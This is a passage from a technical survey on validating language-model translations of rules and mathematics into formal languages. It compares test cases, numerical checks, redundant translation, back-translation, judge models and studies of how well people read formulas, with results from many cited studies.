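Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, give a similar example, in which a wrong constraint changes the best plan with one set of profits but not with another. To find out how good a set of tests is, they insert errors, such as x + y ≤ 7 for x + y ≤ 8, and count how many make a test fail. They also prove that if d of a model's m constraints limit the best plan, tests that check this plan catch a random change to one constraint with probability at least d/m. The proof assumes that changing a limiting constraint always rules out the old plan, but the old plan is still allowed if the change loosens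 the constraint.

### Test lemmas and plugged-in examples

In Lean, a test can be a small lemma about a new definition. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to supply such lemmas with every definition they add. The collection has 2,144 test statements, 2,103 of them proved in the repository. It also has 608 statements about basic properties of definitions. Lean can often prove a test automatically with `decide`, a tactic that computes the answer.

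Simple tests would have exposed two of the faulty definitions described earlier. Nobody could have proved that x + 1 meets the faulty definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients. The faulty definition of polynomial growth holds only for finite groups, so nobody could have proved that the integers satisfy it.

Solved special cases can also test a translation. Hadamard matrices are square grids of 1s and −1s with a certain property, and mathematicians conjecture that one exists in every size 4k. They have proved this for k up to 166, so a disproof of the formal version of one of those cases would point to a faulty definition.

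The tests are most common where examples are easy to find. Of the collection's 1,800 statements from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, 1,455 are tests or other supporting statements, compared with 654 of the 3,424 on Erdős problems. The collection's audit showed that the tests did not keep out every error.

*FormalizeWithTest*, a small software project, tests specifications of programming tasks with the examples that come with them. For the task of adding two numbers, one example is that 2 and 3 give 5:

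```
def add_prop (a b out : Int) := a + b = out
theorem prop_true : add_prop 2 3 5
```

A prover then tries to prove the second line or its negation, and nobody has to write the adding program. One trial used 30 easy contest problems and an old model, Claude Sonnet 3.5. Seventeen of the specifications compiled. Of those, ten passed all their tests, one failed, and the prover couldn't settle the other six.

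Passing every test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the project's documentation suggests, because the examples contain only right answers. A specification that accepts any output would pass them all. A test that includes a wrong answer, such as 2, 3 and 6, would show that the specification accepts too much.

Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, tested model-written conditions on functions' results using a benchmark that includes buggy programs. A good condition should hold for the correct program and fail for the buggy ones. For each task, Lahiri chose the condition that rejected the most buggy programs. In a first round of filtering, which used about 100 new inputs per task, the correct program broke its condition on 6 of 155 tasks, although the task may have ruled out some of those inputs. Of the 116 conditions left after that round, 13 still restricted only the type of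 the result.

### Numerical checks of formulas

A formula comes with a huge supply of test cases, because a computer can evaluate both sides. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, into Lean. One of its formulas is

Γ(s) Γ(1 − s) = π / sin(πs)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. At s = 1/2, both sides equal π. Their checker converts the Lean statement into Python, evaluates both sides at points from the stated domain and flags any difference.

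To measure the method, they put 160 errors into statements from the project. The numerical check caught 111 of them and flagged none of 83 correct statements. Its success depended on the kind of error:

| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong function or other object | 15 of 16 |
| Wrong branch of a complex function | 18 of 20 |
| Wrong index or number type | 14 of 16 |
| Wrong quantifier or limiting behaviour | 9 of 16 |
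| Hypotheses that can never hold | 0 of 20 |

When no point satisfies the hypotheses, the numerical check has nothing to evaluate, so a vacuity check is needed. The numerical check caught 6 of the 17 errors that arose naturally during the project, a lower rate than for inserted errors. The rate for inserted errors therefore probably overstates how well the check works.

On a separate set of graduate-level problems, the check flagged 41 translations labeled "correct". All 41 had a defect, usually in the source text. According to one source, for a certain kind of complex function f, a single constant C satisfies an inequality for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the inequality reduces to |z| ≤ C|z|², which fails when 0 < |z| < 1/C. Several judge models had accepted the translation, which matched the false source.

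Numerical tests also helped confirm misprints in the reference work. One formula had the function θ₄ where θ₂ belongs. At one test point, the left side is about 1.598 and the printed right side is about 0.397. The library's editors have corrected the formula.

The checker can't handle definitions, limits or infinite sums. It can also miss a wrong domain. If a translation covers only positive numbers where the source covers all numbers, both sides still agree at every point tested. At about 20 cents per statement, the check cost three times as much as back-translation.

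### Testing how the best plan responds to a change

Nobody may know the best plan for a large optimisation problem, but people often know how the result should respond to a change in the problem. If the workshop gets more hours, its best earnings can't fall. If a delivery company has nothing to deliver, its cheapest plan should cost nothing. Swapping all the numbers for two otherwise interchangeable products should leave the best total the same.

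Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, built a set of such tests from the theory of linear optimisation. They proved that a faithful model passes all of them, so any failure means the model contains a mistake. They then inserted errors into 326 correct models of word problems. The tests flagged none of the correct models and caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error.

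Of the faulty models, 23.8% still gave the correct optimal value with the original numbers. Comparing that value with a known answer would have missed all of these, but the new tests caught 40.4% of them. An older method flags a model if an extreme change to one resource barely affects the result. It flagged 54.9% of the correct models, because a resource can be so plentiful that changing it has little effect.

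These detection rates apply only when the tester already has a correct description of the problem's structure. Without one, the tests caught 29.2% of all the inserted errors, down from 44.5%, and none of the missing constraints. A model that is missing a constraint still responds consistently to changes in the numbers it does use.

Avoiding false alarms also depends on knowing what each number in the text means, for example whether it is a capacity or a cost. In practice, a language model has to work out these meanings. Among model-written translations that gave the correct optimal value on one benchmark, 155 failed a test, but only 23.2% of those had a real defect. Most of the false alarms came from mislabelled numbers.

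### Consequences that a theorem should have

A theorem about all continuous functions covers infinitely many cases, but people can still say what should follow from it. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded. The set K must also have at least one element:

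```
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x     -- right
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x     -- wrong
```

The second line is trivially true, since x can equal y. The real theorem implies that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a highest value there. This follows from the first line in one step, but the second line doesn't help to prove it.

In this method, a language model writes such consequences, called probes, along with statements that should not follow. A program translates the probes into Lean and gives a prover up to 30 seconds for each. To target likely errors, the program introduces an error into a copy of the source, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, and the model looks for statements that follow from one version but not the other.

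They tested the method on DriftBench, their benchmark of about 2,100 pairs of statements and translations, with errors inserted by fixed rules. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the methods caught these shares of the errors:

| Method | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Consequence probes | 89.6% |
| Judge model | 63.3% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| Testing whether a prover can prove the statement | 41.2% |

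The probes did worst on wrong number types and similar errors, catching 66% of them. On 384 model-written translations that had not been deliberately damaged, the probes agreed with experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other. The agreement scores were 0.77 for the probes and 0.81 for the two experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model scored 0.58.

These results are promising, but the theory behind them has a gap. Mohammad and Sheikh define a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to an acceptable version of the source. In ordinary logic, any two theorems are provably equivalent because each is provable on its own, so the trivial second line above would count as faithful. The probes can expose it only if the prover fails to establish a consequence within 30 seconds, so the result depends on how strong the prover is. Prover failures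 also caused 63% of the false alarms.

One of their examples of an undetectable error is easy to detect with a test case. The source statement is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. The translation replaces groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and the method accepted it as faithful. But the translated statement is false. A counterexample is the map from the natural numbers under addition to the set {0, 1}, where the operation is taking the larger of two numbers. The map sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. Its kernel is trivial because only 0 goes to 0, but it isn't injective because 1 and 2 both go to 1.

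### Judging examples instead of code

People who can't read a formal language can often still identify the right result in a particular case. Zhong, Snell and colleagues tested this with database queries in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022). For each question in English, OpenAI's Codex proposed up to 16 queries. A program then searched for a tiny database on which the queries gave different results, and people chose the right result without seeing any code.

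One question was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A wrong query returned every first name shared by a cat owner and a dog owner. A database of two students, Alice Jones with a dog and Alice Smith with a cat, is enough to expose the error. The wrong query returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets.

The search starts with large random databases and keeps the one that best separates the candidates. It then removes records a few at a time while trying to preserve that separation. In a simulation, the databases for one question had an average of 10 records in total, compared with more than 33,000 in the original sample databases.

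People make mistakes, so the program doesn't discard a query after one unfavourable answer. It multiplies each query's probability by the chance of getting that answer if the query were right. Suppose queries A and B start at 60% and 40%, and people choose correctly nine times out of ten. If someone picks B's result, A's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B's becomes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so B's probability rises to 0.36 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 86%.

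Eleven non-programmers judged 240 questions this way. The resulting queries were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. The database experts who originally wrote the answers were right as often as the non-programmers. Two of the researchers used the same tool to set the standard of correctness, which may have favoured the method. The method can't identify a correct query if all the proposed queries are wrong, whichever examples are chosen.

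Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied programmers using a system called TiCoder. TiCoder ranks tests higher when they split the candidate programs more evenly, so that either answer eliminates many of them. A test that passes on two candidates and fails on three scores 2/3, while one that passes on one and fails on four scores 1/4.

Fifteen programmers, some professionals and some PhD students, each did three tasks. Each task came with five programs, one of them correct. In one condition, the programmers started with the programs. In the others, they first answered questions about two tests, and the system removed programs inconsistent with their answers.

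| What participants did first | Correct | Average time | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Judged whether each test was right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplied the right output for each test | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not. The study was small, and the researchers chose tests that were sure to eliminate at least one wrong program.

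Supplying an output was harder than judging one. In one test, the correct output was the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. The study doesn't show whether they would have rejected 3 if the system had proposed it. Supplying a wrong output eliminates the correct program, so people should be able to skip a test when they are unsure.

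### Shared misreadings and cases nobody can compute

Language models can write tests as well as translations, which saves people work but weakens the check. A model that misreads "over 100" as "at least 100" may also write a test that requires a 100-dollar order to ship free. The translation then passes because both contain the same mistake. Zadorojniy and colleagues have separate model agents write the tests, and their table of outcomes has only question marks for cases where the tests are bad. In Lahiri's experiments, most wrong verdicts came from a model's mistaken assumptions about which inputs a program should accept.

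Lahiri suggests letting users vet concrete tests instead of formal specifications. For the shop, a model could propose the amounts, and the manager could fill in the correct fee for each before seeing the solver's results. Old invoices would be another independent source of correct fees, as long as the rule hasn't changed since.

Some statements have no cases that a computer can work through. Erdős problem 918 is about graphs with more points than there are whole numbers, so nobody can build one and inspect it. Testers can still check the translation against known theorems and expected consequences, but each of those must also be translated, and that translation may be wrong too.

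## Comparing a translation with other translations and asking models to judge it

Test cases help only if somebody knows the right results. When nobody does, another translation of the same text can provide a comparison, or a model can read the translation next to the source text. There are four common methods:

| Method | What happens | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant translation | One or more models translate the source text several times, and a solver compares the results | Two translations are not equivalent |
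| Back-translation | A model turns the translation back into ordinary language, and someone compares it with the source text | The two texts differ in meaning |
| Round trip | A model translates the back-translation into the formal language again, and a solver compares the two formal versions | The formal versions are not equivalent |
| Judge model | A model reads the source text and the translation and grades the match | A low grade |

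### How a disagreement becomes a question

Suppose two models translate "orders over 100 dollars ship free", and one of them writes "at least 100". A solver can compare the two versions:

```
(define-fun rule-a () Bool (=> (> total 100) (= fee 0)))
(define-fun rule-b () Bool (=> (>= total 100) (= fee 0)))
(assert (not (= rule-a rule-b)))
(check-sat)     ; sat, for example total = 100 and fee = 5
```

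The third line has the solver search for an order that one version allows and the other forbids. If it returned `unsat`, no such order would exist and the two versions would be equivalent. Here it returns an order of 100 dollars with a 5-dollar fee. A program can turn this into a question for the manager: "May the shop charge 5 dollars for delivery on an order of exactly 100 dollars?" The manager can answer without seeing a formula, and the answer eliminates one of the versions. Unlike ordinary testing, this method didn't require anyone to think of the 100-dollar order in advance.

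The comparison works only if both translations use the same names. If one model writes `total` and the other `order_value`, the solver treats them as unrelated numbers. Most systems therefore give every model the same fixed vocabulary. The solver may also need background facts. For example, "over 100" and "101 or more" are equivalent if all prices are in whole dollars, but a solver that isn't given this fact can return an order of 100.50 dollars as a counterexample.

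Usually no solver can decide whether two Lean statements are equivalent. A prover has to show that each implies the other, and a failed attempt leaves the question open. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) compared 40 expert-confirmed translations with other translations of the same statements that two judge models had accepted. Lean certified 113 of the 183 pairs as equivalent. The proof of each statement also had to use the other, to rule out the trivial equivalence between any two theorems.

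The other 70 pairs are not known to differ, since showing that would require a case in which one statement holds and the other fails. All 46 pairs whose wording matched apart from superficial differences passed, as did 67 of the 137 pairs with different wording. A standard Lean search command found 105 of the proofs. A small model from 2024, given eight short attempts per proof, found only eight more, so a stronger prover might well have found others.

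### Translating the same text several times

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes VERIMED, a system that looks for ambiguity in medical device requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translates each requirement five times, with a setting that makes its output vary. A solver compares all ten pairs of translations in both directions, which takes 20 short runs per requirement. If any two translations differ, the system flags the requirement.

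The comparison flagged 12 of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Two of the requirements set alarm thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed at exactly 200. The text doesn't settle which threshold applies there, so no translation is wrong. In another example, about a permitted temperature range, the solver returned 33°C and 40°C because the translations differed on whether the range included its limits.

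VERIMED gives these cases to the model, which rewrites the requirement until five new translations agree. A person then reviews the new wording. All 12 requirements reached agreement within five rounds, but this shows only that the model now translates them consistently. The model also chose what happens at 200 mL/min, and a reviewer could easily approve that choice without thinking about it. Asking an engineer about the case first would be safer.

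Hall and Eiers also wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements. One reversed what the machine must do when the fluid is too cold. None of the faulty versions contradicted the other requirements, so a consistency check would have missed them all. Comparing them with the original translations exposed 63. The vocabulary could not express how the remaining one differed from the original.

Concrete cases help models as well as people. The researchers had a model answer 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do, and a solver checked the answers against the formal requirements. The model could correct each answer up to five times. The solver ultimately accepted 55.4% of the answers when the model received no feedback, 80.0% when it saw the violated requirements, and 98.5% when it also saw a counterexample.

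Amazon uses redundant translation to check chatbot answers against written policies. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A model first translates the policy into formal rules, with optional help from people. The system then translates each new answer several times and compares the results before relying on a solver's verdict. The comparison gives some protection against errors in these translations, which people can't check in advance because every answer is new. Amazon sells a version of this as Automated Reasoning checks, where customers set what share of the translations must agree. If too few agree, the service reports the answer as ambiguous.

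Bayless and colleagues report soundness above 99%, meaning that the system almost never called an invalid statement valid. That figure doesn't measure how many valid statements received no verdict. Besides the extra model calls, these missing verdicts are the method's main drawback, because a stricter agreement threshold leaves more answers undecided.

### Choosing which way to be wrong

Majority voting among translations picks the most common reading, which may be too loose. For some uses, only one kind of error is dangerous. A company that enforces a security rule can tolerate a translation that is too tight, because it blocks some permitted set-ups but allows no forbidden ones. A customer who relies on the rule instead needs a translation that assumes no more than the rule guarantees.

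Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, present a method for finding both, developed at Amazon Web Services. A model writes a pool of candidate translations, and a solver groups the equivalent ones and orders the groups from strictest to loosest. To find a translation that is safe to enforce, the search starts with the strictest candidates and tries to loosen them one step at a time. If u is the current candidate and v a looser one, the solver forms

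v ∧ ¬u

which describes exactly the cases that v allows and u forbids. A language model then decides whether these extra cases still comply with the source text. If they do, the search moves on to v, and otherwise it stays at u. A matching search starts with the loosest candidates and finds what a customer can rely on.

Their example is the rule "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated", in a setting that requires two independent layers of protection. The candidates are:

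- certificates on both sides plus a signed token
- certificates on both sides plus an approved network address
- certificates on both sides
- any valid credentials

The first search stops at the top two candidates because certificates alone are only one layer. The second search starts at the bottom and stops at certificates on both sides. Set-ups that combine certificates with some other second layer, such as a fingerprint, fall between these results. The user therefore has to decide whether the second layer must be a token or an approved address, or whether any independent layer is enough.

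The example also shows how much depends on the model's judgement. The second search moved up to certificates because the model treated two layers as requiring them. But a token plus an approved address would also be two layers, so a customer who assumed there were certificates might be mistaken.

Experts assessed 20 cases, all about cloud security, and the method never chose a translation that was unsafe to enforce. Majority voting chose an unsafe one in 25% of the cases, and letting a model pick the most consistent candidate did so in 10%. Judging in small steps seems to matter, because when the same model judged each candidate as a whole, the result was unsafe in 25% of the cases, and the model rejected every candidate in another 30%.

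With only 20 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. In a larger set of 152 statements, a judge model flagged suspicious results, and people confirmed that three were unsafe. Nobody inspected the unflagged results. The program also relies on its strictest candidates being strict enough, but in ten pools from the larger set, none were. The researchers found these cases by hand and counted them as abstentions, but someone using the program would have received a translation. Each step takes several model calls, because the search loosens a translation only if a majority of repeated answers agree.

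### Back-translation and the round trip

Suppose a model translates "members' orders over 100 dollars ship free" but loses the condition about members. Another model, which has not seen the source text, turns the formula back into English:

```
(=> (> total 100) (= fee 0))
"If an order's total is more than 100 dollars, delivery is free."
```

Anyone who compares this with the shop's rule can see that "members" is missing. But a fluent back-translation can hide a mistake. The faulty nurse rule, `patients / nurses ≤ 4`, could easily be translated back as "at most four patients per nurse", which is what the hospital meant but not what Lean computes. Back-translation also missed many of the errors in the DriftBench experiment.

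In the round-trip check, a solver does the comparison instead of a reader. A model translates the English sentence above back into a formula, and the solver compares it with the first formula. In this example the two are identical, so the check passes even though both lack the members. The steps after the first translation don't use the source text, so the check misses an error in that translation if the model describes the formula accurately. A mismatch shows that some step changed the meaning, but the first translation may still be correct.

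Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested the method on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. After a mismatch, a model identified the first step that had gone wrong and repaired it, for up to three rounds:

| Rules | Translating model | Diagnosing model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair | Model calls per repair |
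|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 7.2 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 14.6 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 90.7% | 7.9 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 9.5 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 26.4 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 94.7% | 6.1 |

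GPT-5.2 was poor at identifying which step had caused an error. It picked the first translation in 83% of rounds on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, largely because it was prompted to examine that step first. Each time, the later steps had to be rerun, which made repairs expensive. With GPT-5.2 in both roles, starting over from the source text worked better and cost less than these repairs.

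The higher rates after repair don't mean that the translations improved as much. When Claude diagnosed its own mismatches on traffic rules, it traced only 25% of them to the first translation. The other repairs changed the back-translation or the second formula and left the first formula, which people would use, unchanged.

A small blind check gave a similar result. One of the researchers read 25 of Claude's translations without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that passed were faithful, but so were eight of the 11 that failed. None of the four unfaithful translations was badly wrong. So most of the failures in this sample were false alarms about the translation itself. With so few rules, the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

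A separate language model provided somewhat better evidence by comparing each source text with its back-translation. Before any repairs, it found the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 24.1% of the rules that failed the round trip and 15.1% of those that passed. A failed round trip therefore seems to be a reason to look more closely, but a translation that passes could easily still be wrong. VERIMED's translations of the 64 dialysis requirements all passed, but there could still be any number of omissions in the first step.

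No repair method produced a match for 26 of the Texas rules. Some of these rules needed a concept that the fixed vocabulary lacked. Others had nested conditions, exceptions that the back-translation turned into ordinary rules, or limits that depended on another number. Rules like these are also a good place for a person to start reading.

### How accurate judge models are

A judge model usually receives the source text, the translation and a grading scale. Its accuracy depends partly on the material. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested CriticLean, a model trained for this task, on translations from graduate textbooks. It had correctly judged 83% and 86% of the examples in two older collections, but it judged only 75% of the graduate-level statements and 80% of the definitions correctly. GPT-5.2, with examples from the same textbooks in its prompt, reached 80% on the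 statements and 86% on the definitions.

Zhang and colleagues measured judges in more detail, using 227 university-level statements from four textbooks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded the match between a statement and its Lean translation from 0 to 10. The researchers accepted a translation only if it compiled and both models gave it at least 9. They then compared these decisions with human judgement:

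| Translations | Decision | Humans agreed |
|---|---|---|
| From the researchers' own agent | Accepted (sample of 70) | 67 |
| From the researchers' own agent | Rejected although it compiled (all 67) | 54 |
| From Harmonic's system Aristotle, on a random sample of statements | Accepted (46) | 44 |
| From Harmonic's system Aristotle, on a random sample of statements | Rejected (13) | 10 |

On the random sample, the two-judge rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. An earlier automatic method, LeanScorer, agreed in 45. The rule's acceptances were more reliable than its rejections. Of the seven Aristotle translations that compiled but failed the rule, the reviewers considered three faithful.

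The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 and could search for definitions and read compiler errors, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. One rejected translation was of the statement that a nonempty set of matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the Lean version. That set doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Gemini gave the translation 10 out of 10, while GPT-5.2 gave it 6.

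Not every rejection is the translator's fault, so the researchers also estimated how much of the gap between compiling and acceptance came from real translation errors. People decided this for the agent. For the other systems, which had no tools, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejected translations:

| System | Compiled but rejected (% of statements) | Real translation errors (% of statements) |
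|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Goedel-Prover | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Herald | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 without tools | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools | 1.3 | 0.4 |

A small gap doesn't mean that a system is good. GPT-5.2 without tools had few rejections mainly because it compiled only 54 of the 227 statements.

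Compiler feedback accounted for most of the agent's progress and many of its errors. Letting GPT-5.2 read error messages, with no other tools, raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number the judges accepted from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges' check also rose, from 9 to 76, which fits the warning that a model may change a statement's meaning to get it to compile. Across all the versions with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps but only 11.5% of those that took 19 or more, so a long series of repairs is a sign that the translation may be wrong.

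### When the translator is better than its judge

The researchers then had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Even without tools, these models produced translations that compiled for more than 94% of the statements, and GPT-5.2 accepted each model's translations for 83% of the statements. It rejected 54 of their compiled translations, but the two reviewing models found translation errors in only four. They attributed 32 of the other rejections to GPT-5.2, 11 to faults in the source statements and seven to both.

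Claude Opus 5.5 was both a translator and a reviewer, so it partly reviewed its own work. The two reviewing models had also missed about one error in six on translations that people had checked. Even allowing for that, only about five of the 54 would be real errors. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgement. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two equivalent. In one of these pairs, the translations were identical but received grades of 10 and 2.

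The judge didn't need to get worse for this to happen. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. Out of 1,000 translations, it would reject:

| Unfaithful translations | Unfaithful ones rejected | Faithful ones rejected | Share of rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

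In general, if e is the share of unfaithful translations, m the share of those that the judge misses, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects, the last column is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

As e falls, almost all the translations are faithful, so most of the judge's rejections are mistakes.

Rejected translations are still worth reading. In the last row, a person can find nine of the ten errors by reading the 108 rejected translations instead of all 1,000. Sending rejected translations back for automatic repair is riskier, because most of them were right and the repair might introduce errors. Comparisons between systems also need care, because most of a good translator's measured error rate may come from the judge's mistakes.

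Simple remedies did not help much. Counting a rejection only when Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected the translation raised the share of real errors among the rejections from 7% to 12%. When GPT-5.2 graded each rejected translation five more times, 37 of the 50 wrong or doubtful rejections stood, and it accepted two of the four real errors. Giving it the relevant Mathlib definitions made almost no difference. A concrete objection is more useful than a grade because someone can check it. GPT-5.2 once objected that a product of two swaps was the inverse of the permutation in the source, and a check in Lean showed that the product was the right permutation.

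Nobody reviewed the accepted translations from the two newer models, so their overall error rate is unknown. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen the statements in training.

### Finding the phrase that is wrong

A judge can correctly call a translation unfaithful without identifying what is wrong with it. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called FaithAlign to measure this. It has 460 pairs of mathematical texts and Lean translations. Experts made 4,982 links between phrases and the matching code, and marked each link as faithful or not. They also recorded phrases and pieces of code that had no counterpart.

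In one example, a textbook theorem is about a vector space V, but the translation covers only complex vector spaces. An earlier passage in the book allows real or complex scalars. The theorem's own sentence doesn't mention this, so a judge given only that sentence cannot detect that the translation leaves out real vector spaces.

The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, had an average accuracy of 93.1% on overall verdicts across faithful and unfaithful items. It was much worse at locating defects, scoring 47.8% on a measure that combines the share of defects it found with the share of its reports that were correct. It found every defect in 34.3% of the unfaithful items, but in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When an item had exactly two, it found just one of them 68% of the time.

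A judge model's list of problems is therefore probably incomplete, so the translation needs another full check after someone corrects the listed mistakes. Repeating the same request is not enough, because on average the models missed nearly two thirds of the defects in all three attempts.

The researchers also removed the background passages from some items, which left text with several reasonable readings. The right answer for these items was "undecidable", but GPT-6 Astra gave it only 28.2% of the time. The model could handle the mathematics, since it judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases when the background spelled out each reading. Without the background, it usually supplied an assumption of its own.

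### Mistakes that every translation shares

All four methods can fail in the same way, because translations may share a misreading. If five translations all treat "over 100" as "at least 100", the solver finds them equivalent and no question reaches the manager. A judge model that makes the same mistake will approve them. VERIMED's five translations come from one model, and Acar and Goldweber used Claude Opus 4.6 both to write the candidates and to judge them.

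Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, although using them together is the most common precaution. Of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Gemini accepted 1,309, so requiring both judges to agree changed little. Both gave high grades to a statement about infinite series that used Mathlib's `HasSum`. For real numbers, `HasSum` applies only to series that converge absolutely, a condition missing from the source text. Two of the three human reviewers also missed the added condition.

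Rewording the sentence before each translation may help when the model misreads a particular phrase. A model that misreads "over 100 dollars" may do better with "100 dollars is not enough for free delivery". Someone who knows the rule should write the new wording, since a model that misread the original would repeat the mistake in its paraphrase.

Translating a rule into a second target language helps protect against the peculiarities of any one language. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers, whereas an SMT solver gives −2 for integers. Trying the same cases in both translations would expose the difference. This takes more work, because a single solver run can't compare formulas in two languages directly. The consequence probes described earlier provide another check without a second full translation, although a model writes them too.

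None of these precautions helps much if the source text leaves something out and every model fills the gap in the same way. For 52 of the 85 FaithAlign items with several readings, GPT-6 Astra gave a definite verdict in all three attempts, even though it could judge each reading correctly when the reading was stated. Similarly, if every model assumes that the shop uses the total before applying a discount code, the translations will agree, and only somebody who knows the shop's practice can tell whether they are right.

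## How well people read formal statements

Most translations eventually need a person to compare the formula with the source text and approve it. This check works only if people read formulas correctly. Few researchers have tested whether they do, and the results are not very reassuring.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) report a test at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, in which 62 participants judged rules for simulated robots playing capture the flag on a grid. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a temporal logic with time limits, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps". The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and takes it home while avoiding the red players, who never move.

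For each case, participants saw the starting positions and the rules, and chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that follows the rules wins.
- No plan can follow the rules.
- Some plans that follow the rules lose.

Each person judged 30 of 60 possible cases. They earned 5 dollars for taking part and 67 cents per correct answer, with a bonus for the best score.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the 60 cases, so someone who always answered that they did would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approving the rules. They were right more often than wrong when the rules guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed a loss.

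Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Suppose the only rules are that blue must reach the flag within 20 steps and must always keep away from red. A winning game that follows both rules is easy to picture, but blue can also follow them and never take the flag home.

The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Some cases showed the raw formula, some a decision tree and some an English version with every symbol spelled out. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to how well they answered, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only problem.

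This task is harder than checking a translation, because participants had no sentence to compare the rules with and had to consider every game the rules allowed. To check a translation of "over 100 dollars", a reader only has to compare the phrase with `total > 100`. The 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people judge translations correctly. It is more relevant when the source text is a goal, such as "keep the robot safe", and somebody has to decide whether a set of formal rules achieves it.

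The tendency to approve may carry over more easily. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study of temporal logic, in which people judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. The participants also had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula.

In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement by having them work through examples. The robot now had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. In one condition, participants only judged the rules. In another, they also had to produce routes that followed the rules, and in a third, a program gave them feedback on those routes. Average accuracy was 65%, and the three conditions did not differ significantly. Because the game had changed, the rise from 45% doesn't show that people got better at reading rules.

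### Misread formulas

The earlier study is closer to checking a translation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began it after a research talk whose short introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, many of whom knew some temporal logic, noticed it. The researchers then asked students and experienced researchers to put short formulas into English, and English sentences into formulas:

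| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
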